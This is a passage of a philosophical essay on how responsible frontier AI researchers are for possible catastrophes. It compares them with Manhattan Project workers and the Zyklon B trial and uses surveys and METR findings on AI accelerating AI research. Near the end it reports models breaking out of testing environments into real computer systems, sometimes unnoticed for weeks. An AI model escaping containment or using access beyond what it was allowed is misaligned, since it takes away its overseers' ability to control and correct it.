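The replacement could now be an AI system. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Other analyses of the benchmarks put the speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important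 parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

If the pace of progress has doubled, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) A model's capabilities depend on better methods and on computing power. AI has sped up only the methods, so those must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

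On this model, if AI makes every researcher ten times as fast, each one is about as replaceable as before. A laboratory of 100 equally good researchers would then have the labour of 1,000 unaided ones, and losing one person would reduce it to 990. That would slow progress by about 0.5%, the same as going from 100 researchers to 99 without AI. People become easier to replace if AI does their jobs instead of speeding them up. With 100 people and AI that does the work of another 900, one departure reduces labour from 1,000 to 999 and slows progress by only 0.05%.

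Taste, a sense of which problems deserve attention and which experiments to run, is often said to be the most valuable part of a researcher's job. It is also among the most tacit kinds of knowledge. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of it, the choice and interpretation of experiments. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data, and allowed 40 hours of computing time on one specialised chip for each attempt. The model under test could only describe experiments in general terms. A second AI model, the same in every test, wrote the code and reported the results, so that programming skill would not affect the outcome. The 24 human experts recruited for the study worked in the same way.

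Jaffe and Sherburn scored each model by how much computing time it needed to match the best human attempt at a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per attempt, about a thirtieth as much as an expert. Anyone who can pay for the model can therefore buy a skill that few people had until recently.

Real research is messier than these tests, and a researcher at a frontier company rarely has a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems the drop could be chance. The best human experts also measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, which Claude Fable 5.1 seldom did. None of the 540 model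 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

TasteVal doesn't measure the choice of problems, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives a hint about it. Models chose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. The estimated figure for human researchers was 77%.

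Together these results suggest that automation makes most researchers easier to replace, while those who choose the problems may matter more for a time. If each decision about what to pursue leads to ten times as much work, the waste or danger from a bad decision also grows tenfold. These researchers' added importance could last only until models learn to choose problems too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI can take over the work of improving AI. If AI does take over that work, nobody on the core team will be hard to replace.

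### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this plea in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says that someone else will do it anyway. In full, the reasoning is:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the work.
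2. The result will then be the same.
3. An act can't be wrong because of its result if the result would have been the same without it.

Conclusion: the result doesn't make it wrong for me to do the work.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is about what the scientist may do, not about who is responsible afterwards. Suppose an assassin knows that his employer has a second gunman waiting in case he loses his nerve. He shoots, and the second gunman goes home. The victim would have died anyway, but nobody would deny that the assassin was responsible for the death. If he weren't, neither gunman would be, since the second did nothing to the victim.

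Credit works the same way. Scientists often reach a discovery only months ahead of a competitor, and we still give them the prize.

So being replaceable doesn't remove a person's responsibility for an outcome, but it may affect how much they could have achieved by refusing, and therefore how much we should blame them if they didn't. A machinist with a family to feed, whose resignation would have changed nothing, had a weaker reason to resign than someone whose departure would have stopped the project.

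Some people reject the third premise. Alexander Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that an ordinary person can at least refuse to take part in lies, even if the lies go on to rule the world. Glover thought this gave too much weight to keeping one's hands clean, because it would require people to refuse even when refusing made things worse for everyone else. He preferred to scrutinize the second premise. Refusing can have side effects that the plea leaves out. One person's refusal may make it easier for others to refuse, just as each person who accepts such a job makes it look more respectable. Anyone who uses the plea has to show that these effects are absent, which people seldom do.

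### A replacement at the next desk or at a rival company

The first premise is ambiguous, because "someone else" could mean a new employee of the same organisation or the staff of a different one. The ambiguity matters because scarce know-how makes it harder for the organisation to hire a replacement, but another organisation's staff may still be able to do the work quite easily.

The effect of replacing someone inside a company is hard to judge, because filling one post often empties another. If Anthropic replaces a researcher by hiring one from Google, Google then has a post to fill. The chain stops only when someone arrives from outside the field or a company leaves a post unfilled. How much one person's withdrawal reduces the number of people doing the work depends on how strongly workers and employers respond to pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a 1% rise in pay leads companies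 to cut 1% of the posts. If it also attracts 4% more workers, as it might in an ordinary trade, one person's withdrawal reduces the number by only 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If it attracts only 0.25% more, because hardly anyone else has the skill, the number falls by 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Scarce researchers therefore can't simply assume that someone will fill their place. That assumption was much more accurate for builders at Hanford, since the contractors there replaced a fifth of them every month.

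The opposite is true of replacement by a rival. No other country was close to building a bomb in 1945. Many of the project's scientists had feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close, and the Soviet Union needed four more years even with Fuchs's help. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, seem to be only months apart.

| | Could the same organisation find a replacement? | Would a rival get the same result? |
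|---|---|---|
| The machinist | Yes, almost at once | Only after about four years |
| The core-team researcher | Slowly for a few people, quickly for most | Possibly within months |

So the machinist was easy to replace, but nobody else was about to complete the project, while several companies could complete the core-team researcher's project even if that researcher is hard to replace. If the outcome that matters is Anthropic's next model, the researcher's scarce know-how weakens the reply that someone else would do the work. If it is the first model that can do some dangerous thing, the researcher can still reply that someone else would build it soon, however hard the researcher is to replace at Anthropic.

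Rivals may not always stay so close. If AI speeds up the company with the best internal models more than the others, its lead will grow. If two companies start level and one moves twice as fast for a year, the other would need another year at its own pace to close the gap. It is uncertain whether this is happening. When METR included other developers' models in its measure, the acceleration fell from about 1.9 to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that its models may be less closely fitted to the benchmarks.

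The reply that a rival would do the work is available to a company's whole staff as well as to one researcher. All of Anthropic's staff could point to OpenAI while all of OpenAI's staff pointed to Anthropic. But the reply can't be true of everyone together, because if the staff of every frontier company stopped, no one would be left to do the work soon. It holds for each company only as long as the others carry on. That is a reason to look at what the companies could do jointly, rather than to think that nobody is responsible.

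### What a delay is worth

The second premise says that the result will be the same, but a later result is a different one. Suppose that losing a researcher would set a company back three months in building some new kind of model. If the nearest rival is two months behind, the world gets the model two months later than it would have done. If the rival is a week behind, the delay is a week. The delay is whichever is shorter, the company's setback or the rival's lag. (It could be longer if the rival is copying the leader and has less to copy.)

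Even two months can matter, as the history of the atomic bomb shows. Los Alamos tested its first weapon on 16 July 1945, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry, concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without the atomic bombs. Historians have disputed this ever since. If the survey was right, a delay of a few months, far less than the four years a rival would have needed, would have meant that nobody used the bomb in that war.

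No single machinist could have delayed the project by months. The contractors hired so quickly that Bowls's resignation might have delayed it by a few hours at most. Some of the physicists probably could have delayed it by months, and perhaps some core-team researchers could do the same to their projects today.

A short delay can also matter when the result is very large. If a model led to a medicine that saved 1,000 lives a day, bringing it forward by a week would save 7,000 people. If a model were going to cause a disaster that killed everyone, postponing it by one day would give eight billion people another day, or about 22 million years of life in total. Even if the chance of the disaster were only 1%, the expected gain would be about 220,000 years. This is a reason for the researcher to leave if she expects the model to do more harm than good, and to stay if she expects the reverse.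 The fact that someone else would have done the work a month later doesn't show that her choice made no difference.

A critic could reply that companies make up lost time. If a team falls a month behind, its managers may move people from other projects or buy more computing power, so that the final model is only days late. This is a good reason to think that most individual departures cause very little delay. But it requires an estimate of the delay, and people who say that someone else would do the work usually assume the delay is zero without estimating it.

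### Staying because others would be less careful

A better argument for staying is that leaving would make things worse, not that it would change nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a new chemistry PhD, can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children suffer from the strain. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such research. The colleague replies that the work will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

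The claim here is that George's presence would make the result better. An AI researcher could say the same of herself if she worries about safety and believes that her successor would not. She might insist on a test that someone else would skip, or persuade her colleagues to hold back a model. If she is right, leaving would ease her conscience but make other people less safe.

The comparison with George is imperfect, though, because he can do good by being a half-hearted chemist and slowing the research down, whereas an AI researcher with scarce skills was hired for being extremely useful. Her skill speeds up the model's development while her caution makes the model safer, and these two effects may work against each other.

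Suppose, using made-up numbers, that her skill raises her company's chance of being the first to build a certain dangerous kind of model from 25% to 30%. Suppose her caution lowers the chance of a disaster from 10% to 8% if her company is first, and that the chance is 12% if a rival is first. The overall risk is then 10.8% if she stays and 11.5% if she goes, so she should stay. Now suppose instead that her caution has no effect on her company's decisions, so its risk stays at 10%, and that the rivals are more careful, with a risk of 6%. The overall risk is then 7.2% if she stays and 7.0% if she goes.

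Her decision therefore depends on how much influence she has and how careful her employer is compared with its rivals, and most people would like to think well of themselves on both. The argument also works only if she is easy to replace as an engineer, so that the work would go on without her, but hard to replace as someone who urges caution. That combination is possible, but people usually mean something else when they say that core-team researchers have rare skills.

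The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen has heard many such justifications. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), he describes a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 50%. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, they said that in the meantime they got to have a nice house and car. Most people give better reasons, and Nielsen thinks some are sincere and carefully considered, but too many seem self-serving. Shares in these companies can now make their staff rich, which makes the temptation to find a good argument for staying even stronger.

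Staff at every company can also believe that their own employer is the careful one. If they all do, most of them are wrong, and together they keep all the companies running. Pressure from rivals limits what a careful person can achieve. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

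Williams's own objection is that George should not treat his deepest commitments as one more item in the sum of consequences, to be given up whenever someone else's plans make that efficient. He accepted that consequences matter, and he didn't claim that George must refuse whatever they are. But he thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and not in the same way for what others do because we refused. On this view, if George refuses, the zealous chemist is responsible for the weapons that chemist makes.

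This argument is persuasive for George, who would have to spend his working life on something he hates. It is less persuasive for a researcher who likes the work and fears only where it may lead, since she might lose as much by leaving as by staying. And if a thousand lives depended on George's taking the job, many people would think that preserving his integrity didn't justify refusing it.

A researcher who gives this reason for staying can at least check it by asking which decisions went differently because she was there, and what she would expect a replacement to have done. The argument has some support if, after two years, she can name a dangerous release that she helped to delay, but not if she can name only a faster training run, since the zealous chemist would have done that work too.

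If the model causes a disaster anyway, she will still be one of the people responsible for it. Her reasons for staying may spare her the blame, but only if they were good reasons and she acted on them while she was there. Similarly, the operator who diverts the trolley deserves praise for doing so, even though she caused a death.

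## What the machinist knew and what the AI researcher knows

A researcher can weigh staying against leaving only if she has some idea of what her model might do. Lester Bowls couldn't weigh that choice, because nobody at Hanford told him what the uranium slugs were for. According to the first half of step 5, this difference matters morally, and core-team researchers are more responsible partly because they know more about what they are making.

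### What the wartime workers knew

Only officials and top scientists knew what the Manhattan Project was for, according to *Spotlight*, an article by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History on why people joined. When Bill Wilcox, a young chemist, asked what he would be working on at Oak Ridge, his interviewer said only that it was secret. James Forde, a laboratory assistant at Columbia University who mostly washed test tubes, found out from the headline announcing that the United States had dropped the bomb. Jerry Saucier, who operated a reactor at Hanford, remembered the wages as the only incentive to stay there.

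Ignorance excuses people only if it isn't their own fault. In her 1983 paper *Culpable Ignorance*, the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives premature babies too much oxygen and damages their eyes. He doesn't know the danger, but he would if he had kept up with the medical journals. Wilcox, by contrast, asked and nobody would answer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, had a policy of telling people only what they needed for their own task.

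Still, the workers knew they were doing war work. Dorothy Wilkinson came to Oak Ridge straight from high school because her brother had died at Pearl Harbor and she wanted to help the war effort. She could have foreseen that her job would help kill enemy soldiers, but not that one bomb would destroy a city.

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a person who acts through ignorance acts involuntarily only if they regret it afterwards, so it matters how the workers felt when they found out. Forde remembered saying "Oh my God" when he saw the headline. Herman Snyder, a soldier who worked at Oak Ridge, was elated by the news and said the whole town celebrated. Someone who felt as Snyder did would probably have done the same work if he had known its purpose. Because he didn't know, he still did not choose to build an atomic bomb, but his ignorance is a weaker excuse than Forde's.

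### Knowledge and job titles

Scientists didn't always know much more than the workers. The chemist Glenn Seaborg told recruits that the work was more important than the discovery of electricity and that he would explain when they arrived. But John Shacter, a chemical engineer at Oak Ridge, recalled working day and night, believing he was racing the Germans to the bomb.

Even people who knew what they were building could be mistaken about why it was needed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, joined because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Germany from using one, and he never expected anyone to drop it. When it became clear in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave. The museum describes him as the only prominent scientist to quit before the bombings. Most people on the project didn't learn how little the Germans had achieved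 until after the war, so they had some excuse for continuing that Rotblat lacked. But they kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945, when that excuse no longer applied.

David Greenglass was also a machinist, but he knew far more than Bowls. The Army sent him to Los Alamos in August 1944, where he helped make moulds for explosive lenses, the shaped charges that compress the bomb's plutonium core. That November, according to both of them, his wife told him that the laboratory was building an atomic bomb. She had heard it from his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, a Soviet spy. Greenglass then picked up what he could at work. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier sketches of a lens mould, and in September he gave Rosenberg a rough drawing and description of the plutonium bomb.

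Much of this comes from testimony that Greenglass gave in 1951 while trying to protect his wife from prosecution, and he later admitted lying about his sister Ethel's role. But decoded Soviet messages confirm that he was a source. His information was crude compared with the material from the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

In the winter of 1944, one machinist, Greenglass, knew he was helping to build an atomic bomb, while another believed, or at least joked, that he worked at a chewing gum plant. What people knew depended on where they worked and whom they talked to, and their job titles are a poor guide to it. If Greenglass were the usual example of a machinist, the AI researcher's advantage in knowledge would look much smaller.

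### What AI researchers say they know

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, did pretraining research, the kind of work in the Anthropic advertisements. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

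Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon was leaving the industry. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

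Two senior colleagues then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

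Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects several posts by others who joined in, including one by Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic and called Coxon's view common among her peers. Zeteo asked whether she didn't bear some personal responsibility for the mess. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but thought humanity would be quite lucky to avoid every bad outcome at the current pace. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN a few days later that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

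This is good evidence of what these people believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon offered no documents and no examples of leaders ignoring a warning. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with rivals, and that he was worried about what competitive pressure would lead to.

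Some critics suspected that the fear was a form of marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Coxon's forfeited shares are evidence against this. So is the head of alignment science's admission that his company has no plan, since a company would be unlikely to advertise that.

Marks's remark about seniority could mean that people become more worried as they learn more, or that people who were already worried about powerful AI joined early and rose to the top. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that many insiders bet on AI before anyone else, were repeatedly right, and now trust their forecasts too much. He also thinks life inside the companies distorts people's judgement, especially at Anthropic. On his account, a senior researcher may be more worried than a junior one without knowing any more about the danger.

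A few posts don't show what most staff think, either. Lambert believes that a substantial group at the frontier companies shares Coxon's views, but isn't sure it is a majority. For views across the field, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified that humans lose control of AI. AI Impacts repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in 2023, and the typical answer to the general question was again 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least 10%.

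In 2025 Severin Field published a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like power and self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. That may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because people who aren't worried don't read about them.

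None of these surveys is limited to people who build frontier models, and no published survey seems to be. But they make it hard for anyone in the field to say that the possibility of catastrophe never came up.

### Whether researchers can still plead ignorance

The case against the excuse doesn't depend on team size:

1. Ignorance excuses a person from responsibility for a harm only if they didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know, that their work might lead to it.
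2. Core-team researchers know, or could easily find out, that their work might lead to a catastrophe.
3. What a person knows doesn't depend on how many colleagues they have.

Conclusion: core-team researchers can't plead ignorance if the catastrophe happens, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand.

Most objections are to the second premise, and the first is that experts disagree about the danger. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried about it. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's timetable but accepts that Coxon can testify to what people in the companies think. Lambert considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. The Nobel laureate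 Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, has estimated 10% to 20%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term.

This kind of disagreement gives a researcher reason to lower her estimate, but hardly to zero. Suppose she thinks LeCun is nine times as likely to be right as Hubinger, and that the risk is zero if LeCun is right and 10% if Hubinger is. Her own estimate should then be 1%, which is still an enormous risk when the harm is everyone's death. To get down to one in a million, she would have to be 99.999% sure that Hubinger is wrong.

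Harms short of extinction also matter. Lambert thinks AI could well cause disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* want tighter oversight because of incidents that have already happened. So a researcher who agrees with the sceptics about extinction may still have been warned of smaller harms.

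A more awkward problem is that tying responsibility to belief seems to favour people who don't think about the danger. Suppose three colleagues do identical work and each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/10 for a disaster. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame averages this over the situations each thought possible. A colleague who put the risk at 10% gets 0.01, one who put it at 1% gets 0.001, and one who never considered it gets 0, so the most candid of the three gets the most blame.

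The usual remedy is to calculate blame from what people ought to have believed, which gives all three the same figure. Leaving his journals unread doesn't excuse Smith's doctor, and a researcher who ignores warnings from her own company's alignment lead is in much the same position. Michael Zimmerman, who rejected the idea of responsibility as a pie, would be more lenient. In *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), he argues that we can blame people for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they did while knowing it was wrong. On his view, a researcher who sincerely never saw a reason to look into the risk could be blameless. That is hard to accept when the warnings reached well over 100 million people, but his view does spare someone who studied the arguments honestly and got the answer wrong.

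### Probabilities and surprises

Critics can also say that a probability is not knowledge of a harm. The atomic scientists faced a similar problem in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated from known physics that the reaction would die out because it would lose energy faster than it could produce it. Other physicists could check that calculation, but nobody can check Hubinger's 10% in the same way, because it is a personal judgement about systems that don't exist yet. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI laboratory such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

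But people can be responsible for a harm without knowing that it will happen. A single drunken drive home has much less than a one in a thousand chance of killing anybody, and if it does kill someone, we still blame the driver, even though he would probably have got home safely. The driver's risk is well measured, whereas the risk from AI could be far below 10% or far above it. That makes it hard to say how much blame a researcher would deserve, but we shouldn't treat her as if she had never heard of the danger. If she says "I have no idea how dangerous this is", she is admitting that she can't rule the danger out. Axios compares the situation to boarding an aircraft after Boeing's head of safety has said that the next generation has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

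It is harder to answer the objection that nobody can foresee which capability or use will do the damage. When Vaswani and his colleagues published the Transformer in 2017, they could not have predicted which companies would build on it or what the resulting models would do. Even people watching a model closely can miss a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Lambert, OpenAI sometimes didn't find out for weeks.

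How far this excuses anyone depends on how much detail they must be able to foresee. Kaiserman requires only that a person could have foreseen the kind of outcome that occurred. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground doesn't know which child will pick it up or when, but is still responsible. A researcher who trains a model to find weaknesses in software can foresee that it may break into a computer somewhere, even if she can't name the victim. She may have an excuse if the same model causes harm in a way that nobody had imagined.

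The excuse also gets weaker with time. Vaswani and his colleagues had it in 2017, but a researcher who trained a similar model after the summer of 2026 could not say that a break-in was unimaginable, because she had already read about one. Coxon asks other researchers whether they want to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. These researchers know they lack that understanding. They can't get it by reading a journal, as Smith's doctor could, because nobody has done the research, but they can still decide whether to go ahead without it.

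The last objection is that many people see only their own part of the work. An engineer who spends the week tracing a hardware fault may never think about what the finished model will do. But her excuse is weaker than Forde's, because she knows who employs her and what the company makes, and her colleagues discuss the dangers in public. Wilcox asked at Oak Ridge and nobody would tell him, whereas she is mostly preoccupied with the hardware fault. Data labellers have about as good an excuse as Forde. In 2023 the journalist Josh Dzieza described annotators who worked on projects with meaningless code names, often without knowing which company wanted the labels or why.

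### Changing one thing at a time

The machinist and the researcher differ in both the size of their projects and how much they know, so it helps to consider these differences separately.

| | Doesn't know what the work is for | Knows what the work is for |
|---|---|---|
| Huge project | Bowls | Greenglass |
| Small team | A programmer whose employer has deceived her | The core-team researcher |

Suppose that in late 1944 a foreman tells Bowls that the slugs will become plutonium, that the plutonium will go into a bomb that can destroy a city, and that Germany has stopped trying to build one. Only his knowledge has changed. He has as many workmates as before and cuts the same slugs to the same tolerance. But if he comes back the next morning, we can now ask him why, as we could ask any of the physicists. His contribution is still small, so on Kaiserman's view he is less responsible than the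 designers, but he no longer has the excuse of ignorance, which had separated him from them completely.

Suppose the researcher didn't know what she was helping to build. She is on a team of ten, and nobody else could do her job. Her employer tells her that her code will speed up weather forecasts, and she has no reason to doubt it. The company secretly uses the code to train a model that causes a disaster. She might score high on every measure of causal contribution, yet few people would hold her responsible for the disaster at all.

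In these two cases, knowledge works like a task in Kremer's O-ring model, where a zero on any task makes the whole product zero. If Bowls gets zero for knowledge, anyone who knowingly contributes to a harm, however little, is more responsible for it than he was for the bomb. The researcher would be more responsible than Bowls even if her company employed a million people, all as well informed as she is. Most of the contrast people feel between them therefore comes from choosing a machinist who didn't know.

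To isolate the effect of team size, we have to compare people who know the same amount, such as the researcher and Greenglass, or the researcher and Bowls after his talk with the foreman. The researcher may still be more responsible, but only because she contributes more or has more power, and neither follows from the number of her colleagues.

It is hard to keep a secret from someone in a team of ten, which gives some support to the view that small groups are better informed. But a large organisation can inform thousands of people if its leaders choose to. Bowls was ignorant because of Groves's policy, not because the project was too big for anyone to explain it to him. At Los Alamos, which had a couple of thousand people, Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to allow regular meetings at which cleared scientists discussed the whole project.

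Knowledge of the danger from AI has spread far beyond any core team. An electrician who wires a data centre or a technician in a chip factory may well have seen Coxon's posts. Their work is like Bowls's, but unlike him, they can no longer say they had never heard of the risk. The researcher still knows things that they don't, such as how an unreleased model behaved in last week's tests. If those tests showed it breaking out of its testing environment and she kept quiet, she couldn't plead ignorance of that danger, as the electrician reasonably could.

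## What power staff have to change the course of a project

The second half of step 5 claims that core-team researchers have more power to change what their project does than the machinist had. A researcher who sees an unreleased model break out of its testing environment can report it, but may be unable to do more. This power, which we can call leverage, is different from causal contribution. An engineer may write half of a model's training code and have no say over its release, while a director who has never written any code can vote to hold the model back.

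Several people can also have leverage together that none of them has alone. Suppose ten engineers keep a training run going, and any six of them could manage it. The run would continue if one engineer walked out, but would stop if any five did. Each of those five can truthfully say "I couldn't have stopped it", even though they could have stopped it together.

### The Zyklon B trial

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from one firm for supplying poison gas to the SS. Bruno Tesch owned the firm, which fumigated buildings and was the exclusive agent for Zyklon B east of the Elbe. The gas was an ordinary product for killing lice, but the SS also used it to murder prisoners. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), the prosecution put deliveries to Auschwitz at nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

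Karl Weinbacher was Tesch's deputy and had authority to act for the firm. In a statement published by the National Archives, Tesch said that every incoming order went through Weinbacher, and that Weinbacher ran the firm while Tesch was away, about 200 days a year. Joachim Drosihn, a zoologist, was the senior technician. He also travelled for much of the year and inspected delousing chambers, including some in concentration camps. All three said they had not known about the murders. The court acquitted Drosihn and sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death, and the British authorities executed them.

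The court gave no reasons. The best clue is the summing-up by the Judge Advocate, the lawyer who advised it. He asked whether there was any evidence that Drosihn could influence or prevent the transfer of gas to Auschwitz. If Drosihn couldn't, nothing he knew about how the gas was used could make him guilty.

The principle seems to be that an employee who knows about a wrong involving their organisation is guilty only if they have some power over the organisation's part in it. This fits the treatment of two other employees, the bookkeeper Emil Sehm and the stenographer Erna Biagini. Both testified that they had read reports by Tesch about killing people with the gas, and nobody prosecuted them. Weinbacher's lawyer protested that his client was only an employee too, but Weinbacher, unlike Sehm and Biagini, could have turned an order down.

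Someone may be able to stop their own firm's part in a harm without being able to prevent the harm. Tesch could have stopped his firm's deliveries, even if the SS would have achieved its aims by other means. His lawyer pleaded after the verdict that it certainly would have, but the plea didn't save him. Similarly, a chief executive who can hold back a model has power over the company's part in any harm the model does, even if a rival would release something similar a month later.

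There are good reasons not to rely heavily on Drosihn's acquittal. The evidence that he knew about the murders was weak, and the court may have doubted it. The charge was also about supplying the gas, and every witness who was asked said he had nothing to do with the business side. He may therefore have been acquitted because he contributed nothing to the supply, rather than because he lacked power over it.

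A better test case would be a packer at the factory that made the gas, who knew where it was going. He would have contributed to every delivery he loaded, but could not have delayed any of them for long. The Judge Advocate's words seem to clear him, but Kutz, who treats knowing participation as enough, would hold him accountable. Most AI engineers are more like the packer than like Drosihn, because their work clearly goes into the product.

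Staff also have power beyond their formal authority. Drosihn testified that he once told Tesch he had seen things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity. He could have pressed the point or resigned, though either might have been dangerous. (Weinbacher's lawyer said that the SS would have handed his client to the Gestapo for refusing to supply the gas.) Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Tesch & Stabenow Case* (2017), a German exhibition text, adds that Drosihn had taught courses for the SS, which he denied at the trial, and that he returned to the firm as a partner after his acquittal. The court may have been right to acquit him of supplying the gas, but it's hard to believe that he bore no responsibility.

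Tying responsibility to influence also risks rewarding people for staying powerless. A researcher who skips the meetings where her team discusses a release has less influence over it than one who attends. Her absence shouldn't excuse her, any more than leaving his journals unread should excuse Smith's doctor.

### What single departures changed

Anyone who isn't a prisoner or a conscript can at least leave. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, with no visible effect on the bomb, which the laboratory tested seven months later. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that security officers had suspected him of spying, and that he had agreed to tell colleagues he was leaving for purely personal reasons. His departure could therefore hardly encourage others to leave, one of the side effects that Glover thought could make refusal worthwhile.

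*This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, a Scientific American opinion piece by the mathematician Y Cooper, quotes Rotblat's later explanation of why people carried on. He said the work "becomes an addiction" and they find a justification for it afterwards. Rotblat had much more influence after he left the project. In 1957 he co-founded the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to work against nuclear weapons, and in 1995 he and Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize.

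Ed Newton-Rex, who led the music team at Stability AI, resigned in 2023 because the company trained its models on copyrighted work without paying for it. Suchir Balaji left OpenAI over similar concerns in 2024. Neither resignation ended the practice. Newton-Rex later founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models whose developers got permission to use their training data.

Daniel Kokotajlo got a more definite result from OpenAI. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI dropped them and released most former staff from theirs. His departure helped to change what former staff could say in public, but it didn't change what the company was building.

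A departure can leave a project with fewer people who urge caution. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. OpenAI then broke up the team, and Leike went to Anthropic, where he could do similar work but had no say over OpenAI's models.

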